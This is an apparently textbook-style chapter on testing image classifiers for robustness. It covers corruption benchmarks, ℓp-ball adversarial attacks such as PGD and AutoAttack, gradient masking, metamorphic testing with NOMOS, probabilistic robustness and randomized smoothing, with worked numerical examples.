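*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the work, scores a network on each type of corruption by adding up its error rates at the five levels and dividing the sum by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If a network's error rates add up to 170% and AlexNet's to 400%, the corruption error is 42.5%. The average over all 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

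A network can improve its mCE just by becoming more accurate on clean images. A second score, the relative mCE, therefore counts only the rise in error that the corruptions cause. On this measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress between AlexNet and the later, more accurate ResNet classifiers. Both scores give every corruption type the same weight, so a good average can hide poor results on the types that matter for a particular use. For a car that will drive in fog but never in snow, the separate results for fog and motion blur are more useful than the average.

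Severity levels are not physical units, and *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that equal nominal levels may affect models differently. Some levels also fail to preserve the label. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the object is often no longer visible. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), however, classes common corruptions as safe, on the grounds that they keep the true label even when the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance is large.

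Later benchmarks add other corruptions and tasks. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports results on ImageNet-C̄, which has 10 new corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC, which has 12 based on three-dimensional scenes. It also uses corrupted data sets for finding objects in images and for labelling each pixel.

ImageNet-C has become less informative for models trained on images from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found images with noise, blur and compression similar to ImageNet-C's in LAION, a large public training set of web images. A high score may therefore mean only that a model has seen these effects before. For example, *DINOv3* (2025) reports that Meta's image model of the same name was the most robust on ImageNet-C of those compared, but this result alone cannot show how the model would handle an unfamiliar disturbance.

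Li and colleagues built a replacement with six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, each at five levels. They simplified the task to 16 broad classes so that people could take the same test. The table gives the accuracy of one large model trained on web images, before and after extra training on the same distortions. Its accuracy on clean images was 99.8% before that training.

| Distortion | Effect | Before | After |
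|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | Patches of other images cover parts of the object | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace the tiles of the image | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Bent line segments replace the image | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping shapes clutter the image | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitched | Parts of the image and its colours shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% |
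| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring squares become lighter or darker | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The improvement shows that the distorted images still contain enough information to identify most objects. Li and colleagues tested 58 models, and the best matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most distortions, although people did better on the strongest vertical lines.

### The dispute over ℓp balls

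Much of the research on attacks and defences limits input changes to a ball in an ℓp distance, such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted well over fifty papers with essentially the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small ball. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example.

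Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to evade automatic detection, because viewers will tolerate it. A spammer can design an image from scratch, with no original to stay close to. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues also object that the balls leave out subtle changes, such as shifting an image by one pixel, which is hard for a person to notice but usually large in any ℓp distance.

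Carlini and colleagues agree that this model of an attacker is "highly limited" but defend it because a precise set of allowed changes makes a claim of robustness falsifiable. They also think a system that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Worst-case search is useful even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

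The two sides are closer than they seem, and Ian Goodfellow co-authored both papers. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the norm-ball setting a "toy game", valuable for basic research but not a model of practical security. The two sides disagree mostly about how much we can infer from a result inside the ball about anything outside it.

The defenders' argument is convincing when the realistic set contains the ball, as it does for an attacker who can edit pixels freely. It does not apply to the thermometer and pressure gauge above, because the ball contains errors that those sensors cannot make. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, as the results for rotated images show. Even as a minimum test, a ball has to be small enough that the correct answer is the same for every input in it.

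### When the true label changes

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies the effect of making the ball too large. For each input, there is a smallest change that turns it into an example of another class. If the ball extends beyond this distance, a model that gives the same label throughout the ball must mislabel some inputs.

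They tested this on MNIST with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, or 102 of 255 grey levels. An algorithm altered 100 digits within this radius to resemble other digits, and one of the researchers altered 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of these images. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37 of the automatic examples and for 88% of the handmade ones.

The researchers then tested a model proven to keep the correct label for 87% of test images at this radius. On the 100 automatic examples, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct but used the wrong requirement. A network could meet that requirement on purely black and white digits by rounding each pixel to black or white, since a change of 0.4 never takes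 a pixel past the midpoint. However, people looking at the grey pixels before rounding may see another digit.

Some harmless changes are larger than some that alter the label, so a smaller radius does not fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

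Even the common radius of 8/255 can be too large. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best CIFAR-10 model at this radius, and it misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled those images. By their criteria, 727 no longer showed a recognisable object of the original class. Excluding these images raises the model's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study was small and the human judges were not independent, but it suggests that over a quarter of the apparent failures were flaws in the test and the rest were errors of the model.

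Verifiers can return the same kind of doubtful counterexample. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, call a counterexample a false positive if a domain expert would accept the network's new answer, for instance because a digit looks like both a 4 and a 9. Asking an expert about every image is impractical, so they used nine other MNIST classifiers and accepted any label that at least three chose.

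For one network and a radius of 0.03, this method marked 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) as false positives. A manual check removed 13 of these and added 44 that the classifiers had missed, which brings the total to 79, or 11.4%, although the paper gives the rate as 12.86%. The classifiers had found 35 of the 79 false positives, fewer than half.

Afzal and colleagues also changed the requirement to let the network give any label that the group accepted for the original image. The share of false positives fell to 3.2%, but the number of images with a proof of robustness rose only from 294 to 307, because most of this network's failures were genuine.

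### What a perturbation specification must record

A specification needs enough detail for another person to generate the same changes and judge whether they are realistic. The entries below are for an imaginary camera that reads road signs.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Input and scale | Camera image before resizing, 0 to 255 per channel |
| Operational design domain | Daylight, dry weather or light rain |
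| Allowed changes | Rotation up to 2 degrees, brightness shift up to 10 levels, noise up to 8 levels per channel |
| Combination | All three together, in that order |
| Basis for the limits | Mounting tolerance, camera data sheet, noise measurements |
| Cause of the change | Chance, with no attacker |
| Acceptable result | Same type of sign |
| Evidence that labels stay valid | Several people label a sample of images at the limits |
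| Processing details | Black fill for empty corners, values rounded to whole levels |

The scale of the pixel values matters because many programs rescale images before the network receives them. If a program divides values between 0 and 1 by 0.25, a radius of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes 0.125. Combining different kinds of change matters because the errors can add up. Engstrom and colleagues found that ℓ∞ perturbations and rotations together reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects. The method used to fill the empty corners of a rotated image also matters, since networks trained with one method did much worse with another.

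If someone might attack the network, Carlini and colleagues recommend stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the road-sign camera, the goal might be to make the network classify a stop sign as any other sign, or specifically as a speed limit sign. The attacker might know the network's weights or only see its outputs, and might be able to edit the digital image or only put stickers on the sign.

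## Searching for violations by testing

Once a specification defines the allowed input changes, a tester can search them for a counterexample. If the search finds none, the network may be robust, or the search may have been too weak to find one.

### One step along the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers use a gradient, usually that of the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the correct label. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value changes. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack adjusts the input to raise it.

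The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here L(x) is the loss, ∇L(x) is its gradient with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with 1, 0 or −1. Each coordinate of x with a non-zero gradient entry therefore moves by the radius ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model with two classes, no perturbation within the same ℓ∞ radius raises the loss more.

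In the example network, (0.5, 0.5) belongs to class A, so the attack tries to raise the output above 1.25. Raising x1 by 0.13 gives (0.63, 0.5), where the output is 0.63 + 0.63 = 1.26 and the class changes to B. Raising x1 by only 0.12 gives an output of 1.24, which is still class A. The network's two linear formulas meet at (0.5, 0.5), so the gradient of the output is (1, 1) on one side and (2, 0) on the other. Software usually takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, which makes the gradient (1, 1). The attack then raises both inputs by 0.13, and the output is again 1.26.

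Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST with a radius of 0.25, at which people can still easily read the digits. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Several smaller steps

A single step can miss a counterexample because the gradient may change along the way. For example, with the input (0.7, 0.68) and a radius of 0.1, the output is 1.4, which is class B, so the attack now tries to lower it. The gradient of the output is (2, 0), so the fast gradient sign method moves only x1, to 0.6. The output falls to 0.6 + 0.68 = 1.28, which is still class B.

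Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The step size is α, and Π moves the result to the nearest allowed input. For an ℓ∞ ball, Π sets any coordinate outside its allowed range to the nearest end of that range. With α = 0.05, the first step from (0.7, 0.68) leads to (0.65, 0.68). Now x2 is the larger coordinate, so the gradient of the output is (1, 1) and the second step lowers both coordinates, giving (0.6, 0.63). The output there is 1.23, which is class A, so PGD has found a counterexample that the single step missed.

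In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They accepted that much worse inputs might exist in isolated spots, and that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst one.

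### The parts of AutoAttack

PGD requires a tester to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a bad choice makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed combination of four attacks called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
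- APGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, with the same nine targets.
- Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses only the network's scores.

The first three attacks in AutoAttack are white-box and need access to the network's gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, is black-box and needs only the network's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

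APGD runs for 100 steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball, to explore the whole ball. It checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 steps and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size to refine the result and continues from the best point found so far.

The second attack uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss ("logits" is another word for scores). In its basic form, it is

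DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct. The loss is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5, and it becomes positive when another class has the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change this loss, but with the cross-entropy loss, the probability of the correct class then rounds to 1 and the gradient to 0.

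The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, the best ordinary version of PGD left an average of 54.84% of images correctly classified, and APGD left 54.00%. Switching APGD to the DLR loss reduced this to 48.53%. For one CIFAR-10 network, APGD left 89.48% correct with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with a targeted DLR loss.

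### Robust accuracy and the current records

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which an attack finds no counterexample. This figure is an upper limit on the share of test inputs for which the network is both correct and robust, because a better attack can only lower it. Robust accuracy means little unless it is reported with the data set, distance, radius and attack.

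RobustBench, an online leaderboard, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest that any known attack has produced. The *RobustBench* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces the project's rules for submissions, which generally require a network to have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and compute its output without solving an optimisation problem. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

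The leading entries in 2026 were as follows. The ImageNet figures come from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, which analysed the leaderboard in July.

| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy without attack | Under AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
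| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | Not given |

For comparison, a CIFAR-10 network without a defence has an accuracy of 94.78% on ordinary images and 0% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the first network in the table, and over a quarter of its failures may be due to flaws in the test.

MeanSparse modifies a trained network to remove small variations in its internal values. It seemed to raise the CIFAR-10 record by 1.57 points, but an attack adapted to it brought the accuracy down to 0.61 points below that of the original network. With another base network, an apparent gain of 1.01 points became a loss of 2.13. The ImageNet leader also uses MeanSparse, so its accuracy of 62.12% may be an overestimate.

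The leaderboard is also incomplete. Bunzel found no network newer than 2024 among its entries, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, well above the leaderboard's highest figure.

### How weak tests overstate robustness

A defence can prevent an attack from using the gradient without removing the counterexamples. This is called masking, or obfuscating, the gradient. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes two common ways to do this. The network can include a step with no useful gradient, or a random element that makes the attacker's estimate of the gradient wrong.

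For example, suppose someone tries to protect the example network by rounding each input to one decimal place. A tiny change to an input almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. A gradient attack that starts at (0.5, 0.5) never moves and finds no violation at any radius. Rounding does help a little, because the class now stays the same for changes of less than 0.15 instead of up to 0.125, but the test makes the network look completely robust.

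A tester can get around this by running the network with the rounding but calculating the gradient as if the rounding returned its input unchanged. The example network's gradient is then (1, 1) again. With a radius of 0.2, one step leads to (0.7, 0.7), where the output is 1.4 and the class is B. This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) notes that it is essentially a method developers already use to train networks with low-precision numbers. BPDA also exposed the overestimate for MeanSparse.

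Very large scores can also make the computed gradient zero. If the example network's scores are 0 for class A and 1,000 × (N(x) − 1.25) for class B, every input keeps its class. At (0.5, 0.5), the score for class B is −250, so its probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is also zero and the attack stops. Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 network. APGD with the cross-entropy loss gave a robust accuracy of 79.67%, while AutoAttack gave 40.22%. The network's developers had used a better test and reported 43.17%.

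If a defence is randomised, an attack can average the gradient over several runs at the same input. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient calculations at each step of their attack on one such defence. The defence's robust accuracy fell to 26.3%, compared with the 52.8% its developers had reported.

PGD can also overestimate the robustness of networks without obvious gradient masking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares PGD with 100 steps against AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images. On 11 of the defended networks, PGD gave a robust accuracy 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. The difference can change how networks rank, as when one network had a higher robust accuracy than another under PGD (48.4% vs. 46.0%) but a lower one under AutoAttack (42.4% vs. 43.1%).

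In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 networks from recent papers on defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The following CIFAR-10 results are for an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255:

| Defence | Original paper | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |
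| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.32% | 0.28% |

Adversarial training, or training on the results of an attack, lost only 3 points, so PGD had been a fairly good test of the network for which Mądry and colleagues made their conjecture. It was a poor measure of progress for other methods. Under PGD, feature scattering and adversarial interpolation had seemed about 14 and 22 points better than adversarial training, but both were more than 7 points worse.

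AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. The measured robust accuracy of the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, later fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers ran Square Attack with 30 restarts. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench invites attacks designed for a particular defence, partly because developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

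### Checks on the test itself

Several inexpensive checks can reveal a weak attack:

- **Increase the radius.** A larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so robust accuracy should never rise. If the ball covers the whole input domain, a classifier that uses more than one class has a counterexample for every input. An attack that still fails there is faulty.
- **Add steps and restarts.** If the result keeps falling, the search has stopped too early. A stable result is weaker evidence, since the loss can level off far below its true maximum.
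- **Inspect and rescale.** Many zeros in the gradient are a warning. Dividing all the scores by 10, 100 or 1,000 never changes the class, so it should not change the robust accuracy either.
- **Try an attack without gradients.** A white-box attack has more information than a black-box attack and should normally do better. On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack left 20.44% of images correct, while the better of the two APGD attacks left 32.34%.
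- **Transfer counterexamples.** If a defence modifies an existing network, perturbations that fool the original may fool the new version too. In one case, transferred perturbations helped to reduce the robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

Software can do some of this work. The automatic check in *Auto-ART* (2026) recognised 11 of 12 set-ups already known to mask gradients. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be much lower, and the result does not show whether the check would recognise new kinds of gradient masking.

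### Testing relations without a correct answer

The attacks above need a correct label or at least a reference class. Many tests of machine-learning software also compare a result with an expected value. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) examined the test code of 11 open-source projects and found that a frequent strategy was to accept any output within a small tolerance of the expected value. This works for checking a calculation but not a credit score, because nobody knows the exact score a particular applicant should receive.

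Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking how outputs relate to each other. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then compares the two outputs. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a database search. If a search with fewer restrictions returns fewer records than the original search, the database has a bug, even if nobody knows how many records either search should return. A metamorphic test that runs a model k times checks for a violation of a k-safety property.

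Metamorphic testing already existed for particular kinds of model, such as image classifiers and translation systems. Christakis and colleagues designed NOMOS, a general language for specifying these tests. The user writes the relation in NOMOS, and a program generates the tests from it.

### A NOMOS test, step by step

One of their examples uses data from COMPAS, the commercial tool for assessing the risk of reoffending. The model predicts a low, medium or high risk, coded as 0, 1 or 2. The requirement is that a person with more felonies, and otherwise the same record, must not receive a lower predicted risk. The specification has five parts:

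1. **Input.** The test needs the record of one person, x1.
2. **Transformed input.** It reads the number of felonies in x1 and adds a random whole number from 1 to 10. It then creates a second record, x2, which has the new number and is otherwise identical.
3. **Precondition.** The new number of felonies must not exceed 20, which keeps the test within a sensible range.
4. **Model calls.** A short piece of Python code runs the model on both records and stores the predicted risks as d1 and d2.
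5. **Postcondition.** The first risk must not exceed the second, so d1 ≤ d2.

NOMOS translates the specification into a Python program that repeats these steps with new random choices. If a draw violates the precondition, the program discards it and tries again. If the postcondition fails, the program stores the case as a bug unless it has already found the same one. In the experiments, the program drew each COMPAS record from the test set and ran 5,000 valid tests for each relation.

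Suppose the program draws a person with two felonies and adds three. If the model predicts medium risk for two felonies and low risk for five, the postcondition becomes 1 ≤ 0, which is false, so the two records form a counterexample. If the program draws someone with 15 felonies and adds eight, the total of 23 breaks the precondition, so the draw does not count.

The Python code can call the model any number of times, so the language is not limited to pairs. The code can also use known labels. For MNIST, the relation is that if a network recognises a blurred digit, it should also recognise the sharp original.

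### What NOMOS found

Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 relations for six data sets and found violations of 24 of them. The last column below gives the total number of distinct violations found across all of a model's relations, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Model | Relations tested | Relations violated | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | 12 | 7 | 960.0 |
| COMPAS, decision tree | 12 | 6 | 294.8 |
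| German credit, neural network | 10 | 6 | 295.2 |
| German credit, decision tree | 10 | 6 | 286.9 |
| MNIST digits | 1 | 1 | 22.4 |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 1 | 14.2 |
| Hotel reviews | 4 | 4 | 3,288.0 |
| Lunar lander | 2 | 2 | 3,459.0 |

In 5,000 tests of the COMPAS network, the relation about additional felonies failed an average of 42.9 times, or 0.9%. The same relation for misdemeanours, which are less serious offences, failed an average of 619.7 times, or 12%. These percentages depend on how the program creates the second record, so they do not measure how often real people would receive inconsistent predictions.

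The hotel relations concern the positive and negative comments in a review. For example, adding another guest's complaints should not make the model judge the review more favourably. The model violated each of the four relations in 15% to 18% of the tests. It judged 82% of ordinary reviews correctly, but that accuracy does not measure how often it violates the relations.

For the lunar lander, the test changes the height of the ground. Lower ground gives the lander more time, so it should land successfully at least as often. But the engines are partly random, so a single crash could be bad luck. The program therefore draws ten random seeds, numbers that fix the random events of a game, and plays one game per seed from each of the two starting positions, so checking the relation takes 20 runs. Both positions use the same seeds so that the easier one does not get worse luck. The program then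 compares the number of successful landings from each position.

Conversely, the second lander relation requires that raising the ground must not lead to more successful landings. It failed in an average of 3,334.5 tests, or 67%, compared with 124.5 for the first relation. A failure rate this high is a reason to check the relation as well as the controller, because higher ground may not always make landing harder.

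### When a test finds nothing

A test that finds no violation proves the requirement only if it covers every case. For example, if a sensitive attribute has five possible values, five runs are enough to prove dependency fairness for one person. A ball of images contains far too many images to test each one, so a search with different settings or starting points might still find a violation that the first search missed.

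The COMPAS results show that a test can find no violations even when they exist. Christakis and colleagues also tested the felony relation in reverse, so that fewer felonies must not lead to a higher predicted risk. Both versions set the same requirement for any pair of records that differ only in felonies, yet testing found 42.9 violations on average with the first version and none with the second. This is likely because the first version adds felonies to a real record, which can create unusual records, while the second can only remove felonies that a real record already contains.

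Whether testing finds a violation also depends on chance. The COMPAS network violates the relation about additional previous offences, but ten runs of 5,000 tests found an average of 0.5 violations per run. At least five of the runs therefore found none.

A model can also pass a test because it ignores the feature being tested. Six of the 30 relations had no violations in any model, and for four of them the relevant feature almost never affected the prediction. Checking whether the feature ever changes the output would reveal this.

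Proofs can limit how many violations a good attack may have missed. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. A verifier has proved that at least 32.24% of the images are correctly classified and robust, which leaves only about 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided. RobustBench gives no such lower limit for the leading CIFAR-10 network, so the 73.71% it lists is only an upper limit on that network's robust accuracy.

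A tester can calculate how likely random tests are to miss a problem of a given frequency. This is an advantage over gradient attacks, which do not sample at random and so give no comparable probability when they fail to find a counterexample.

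## Estimating how often outputs change

A counterexample shows that a network can fail, but not how often it will. If input changes happen by chance, as with sensor noise, how often the network fails may matter more than whether it can fail. Estimating this frequency requires a specification that also states how likely each perturbation is.

### Probabilistic robustness

The probabilistic robustness of a network at an input x₀ is

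PR(x₀) = P(class(X) = class(x₀))

where X is a random input that follows a stated distribution around x₀. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) explains this probability as a long-run share. If someone kept generating random perturbations, it is the fraction that would leave the class unchanged. The measure goes back to Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, who estimated the opposite, the probability of a violation. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, compare the output with the correct label instead of class(x₀), so their version gives a different result wherever the network misclassifies x₀ itself.

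In the example network, the worst perturbation of (0.5, 0.5) within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.13 changes the class, but only about 1.9% of uniformly distributed ones do. At a radius of 0.2, the share is about 20.5%. The choice of distribution can matter even more than the radius:

| Error in each input | Share of perturbations that change the class |
|---|---|
| Normal, with a standard deviation of 0.13/3 | 0.2% |
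| Uniform between −0.13 and 0.13 | 1.9% |
| Either −0.13 or 0.13, with equal probability | 50% |

A failure rate means little without the distribution from which the inputs were sampled. If that distribution is unknown, a tester can report the highest failure rate across several plausible distributions. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for this case.

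### How many trials are enough

If the true failure rate is q, the chance that n independent trials produce no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. This bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A thousand trials without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. A bound of one in a billion needs about three billion such trials, which would take 35 days at 1,000 runs per second. If failures occur, about 100/q trials are enough to estimate the failure rate q with a standard error of a tenth of its value. For the rate of 1.9%, that is roughly 5,000 trials.

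These formulas assume that the tester fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the result after every trial and stops as soon as it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) avoids this problem with adaptive concentration inequalities, which stay valid however often the tester checks. The paper's tool, VeriFair, checks requirements on groups, such as that women receive job offers at at least 80% of the rate for men. VeriFair reached a decision for a network with about 16 million parameters in 697 seconds, with an error probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰. It may never finish if the true ratio is exactly 80%.

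That tiny error probability accounts only for sampling error. The tester also has to supply a population model, a description of how common each kind of applicant is. In one of the paper's examples, a program offers a job to anyone who has more than five years of experience or attended one of the five highest-ranked colleges. The population model gives men an average of 15 years of experience and women an average of 10. Women then receive offers at 86% of the rate for men, so the program passes. If women averaged 8 years instead, their rate would be 75% of the men's and the program would fail.

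### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Plain sampling is too slow for very rare failures. Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, an older statistical method that treats a rare event as a chain of common ones. It needs a score that shows how close each input is to failing. For the example network, the output can serve as the score, since failure means an output above 1.25. With a radius of 0.126, about 0.4% of uniform perturbations fail, and the method works as follows:

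1. Generate 10,000 random perturbations and find the output that the highest 10% exceed, which is about 1.204.
2. Discard the other 90% and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 points again.
3. Move each point in many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the square or lowers the output below 1.204. This spreads the copies over the region above that level.
4. Repeat the process from the new points. The highest 10% now exceed about 1.247.
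5. In the third round, about 40% of the points exceed 1.25, so the search ends. The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

Estimating a failure rate of one in a billion takes about nine rounds. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 points and 1,000 steps per round, which adds up to fewer than 100 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need a billion runs to produce one failure on average.

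One test of splitting used 500 requirements for a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 were false. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes and 10 billion samples for each one, and still found none for the eight requirements whose counterexamples were rarest.

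If there are no failures, the search stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a chosen threshold. A result of zero does not prove that there are none, because the random steps may never reach a small, isolated region of failures. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) decided against using the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

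### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues use random trials for a different purpose, to guarantee that no perturbation within a radius changes the class. They build a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, on top of the original network, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise to the input, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and returns the class that the base classifier most often gives to the noisy copies.

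Their procedure for certifying one input has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies, such as 100, and pick the most common class.
2. Run it on many new copies, such as 100,000, and count how often that class appears. Using new copies keeps the choice of class from biasing the count.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound p on the true probability of the class.
4. If p is above 0.5, return the class and the ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, decline to answer.

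Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is about 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A smaller sample gives a smaller certified radius for the same observed share. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies give the class, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.989 and the radius is 0.57. If 990 of 1,000 do, the bound is 0.976 and the radius is 0.49.

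The formula comes from the worst case, the base classifier whose smoothed class changes most easily. Among all classifiers that give the class to a share p of the noisy copies, this one has a straight boundary at right angles to the perturbation, Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the input. Moving the input a distance r towards the boundary reduces this gap by r/σ standard deviations. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, a move of 0.25 reduces it from 2.33 to 1.33, and the class still has a probability of 91%. The probability falls to 50% at a distance of 0.58. Any other base classifier with the same p gives the class at least as high a probability at each distance, so the radius is valid whatever the network's structure.

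*Lipschitz Thinking* restates the result as a Lipschitz condition. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the probability of a class gives a function of the input whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ in ℓ2 distance, even if the base classifier changes abruptly.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that certifies it and then installs only the network inside it has no guarantee. With σ = 0.1, the example network assigns class A to 88% of noisy copies of (0.5, 0.5), so the certified radius is 0.118, slightly less than the network's ℓ2 distance of 0.125 to the boundary. At (0.62, 0.62), the network's output is 1.24, which is class A, but the smoothed classifier returns class B because the network assigns about 60% of the noisy copies to class B.

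The deployed system must therefore take a vote for every input, although it needs fewer copies to predict a class than to certify a radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues made a prediction from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds. The vote was too close to decide for 12% of the images with 100 copies, and for 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the system decline to answer by changing an input so that the vote is nearly tied.

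The guarantee is also statistical. Researchers usually set the error probability to 0.1%, so among 10,000 certified images, up to ten on average could have a radius that is too large. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this is unacceptable for security-critical uses and that a lower error probability would need far more samples. The second objection seems overstated, because if the network gives every noisy copy the same label, reducing the error probability from 0.1% to 0.0001% only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the error probability.

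### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies at the stated radius. An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel or about 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels.

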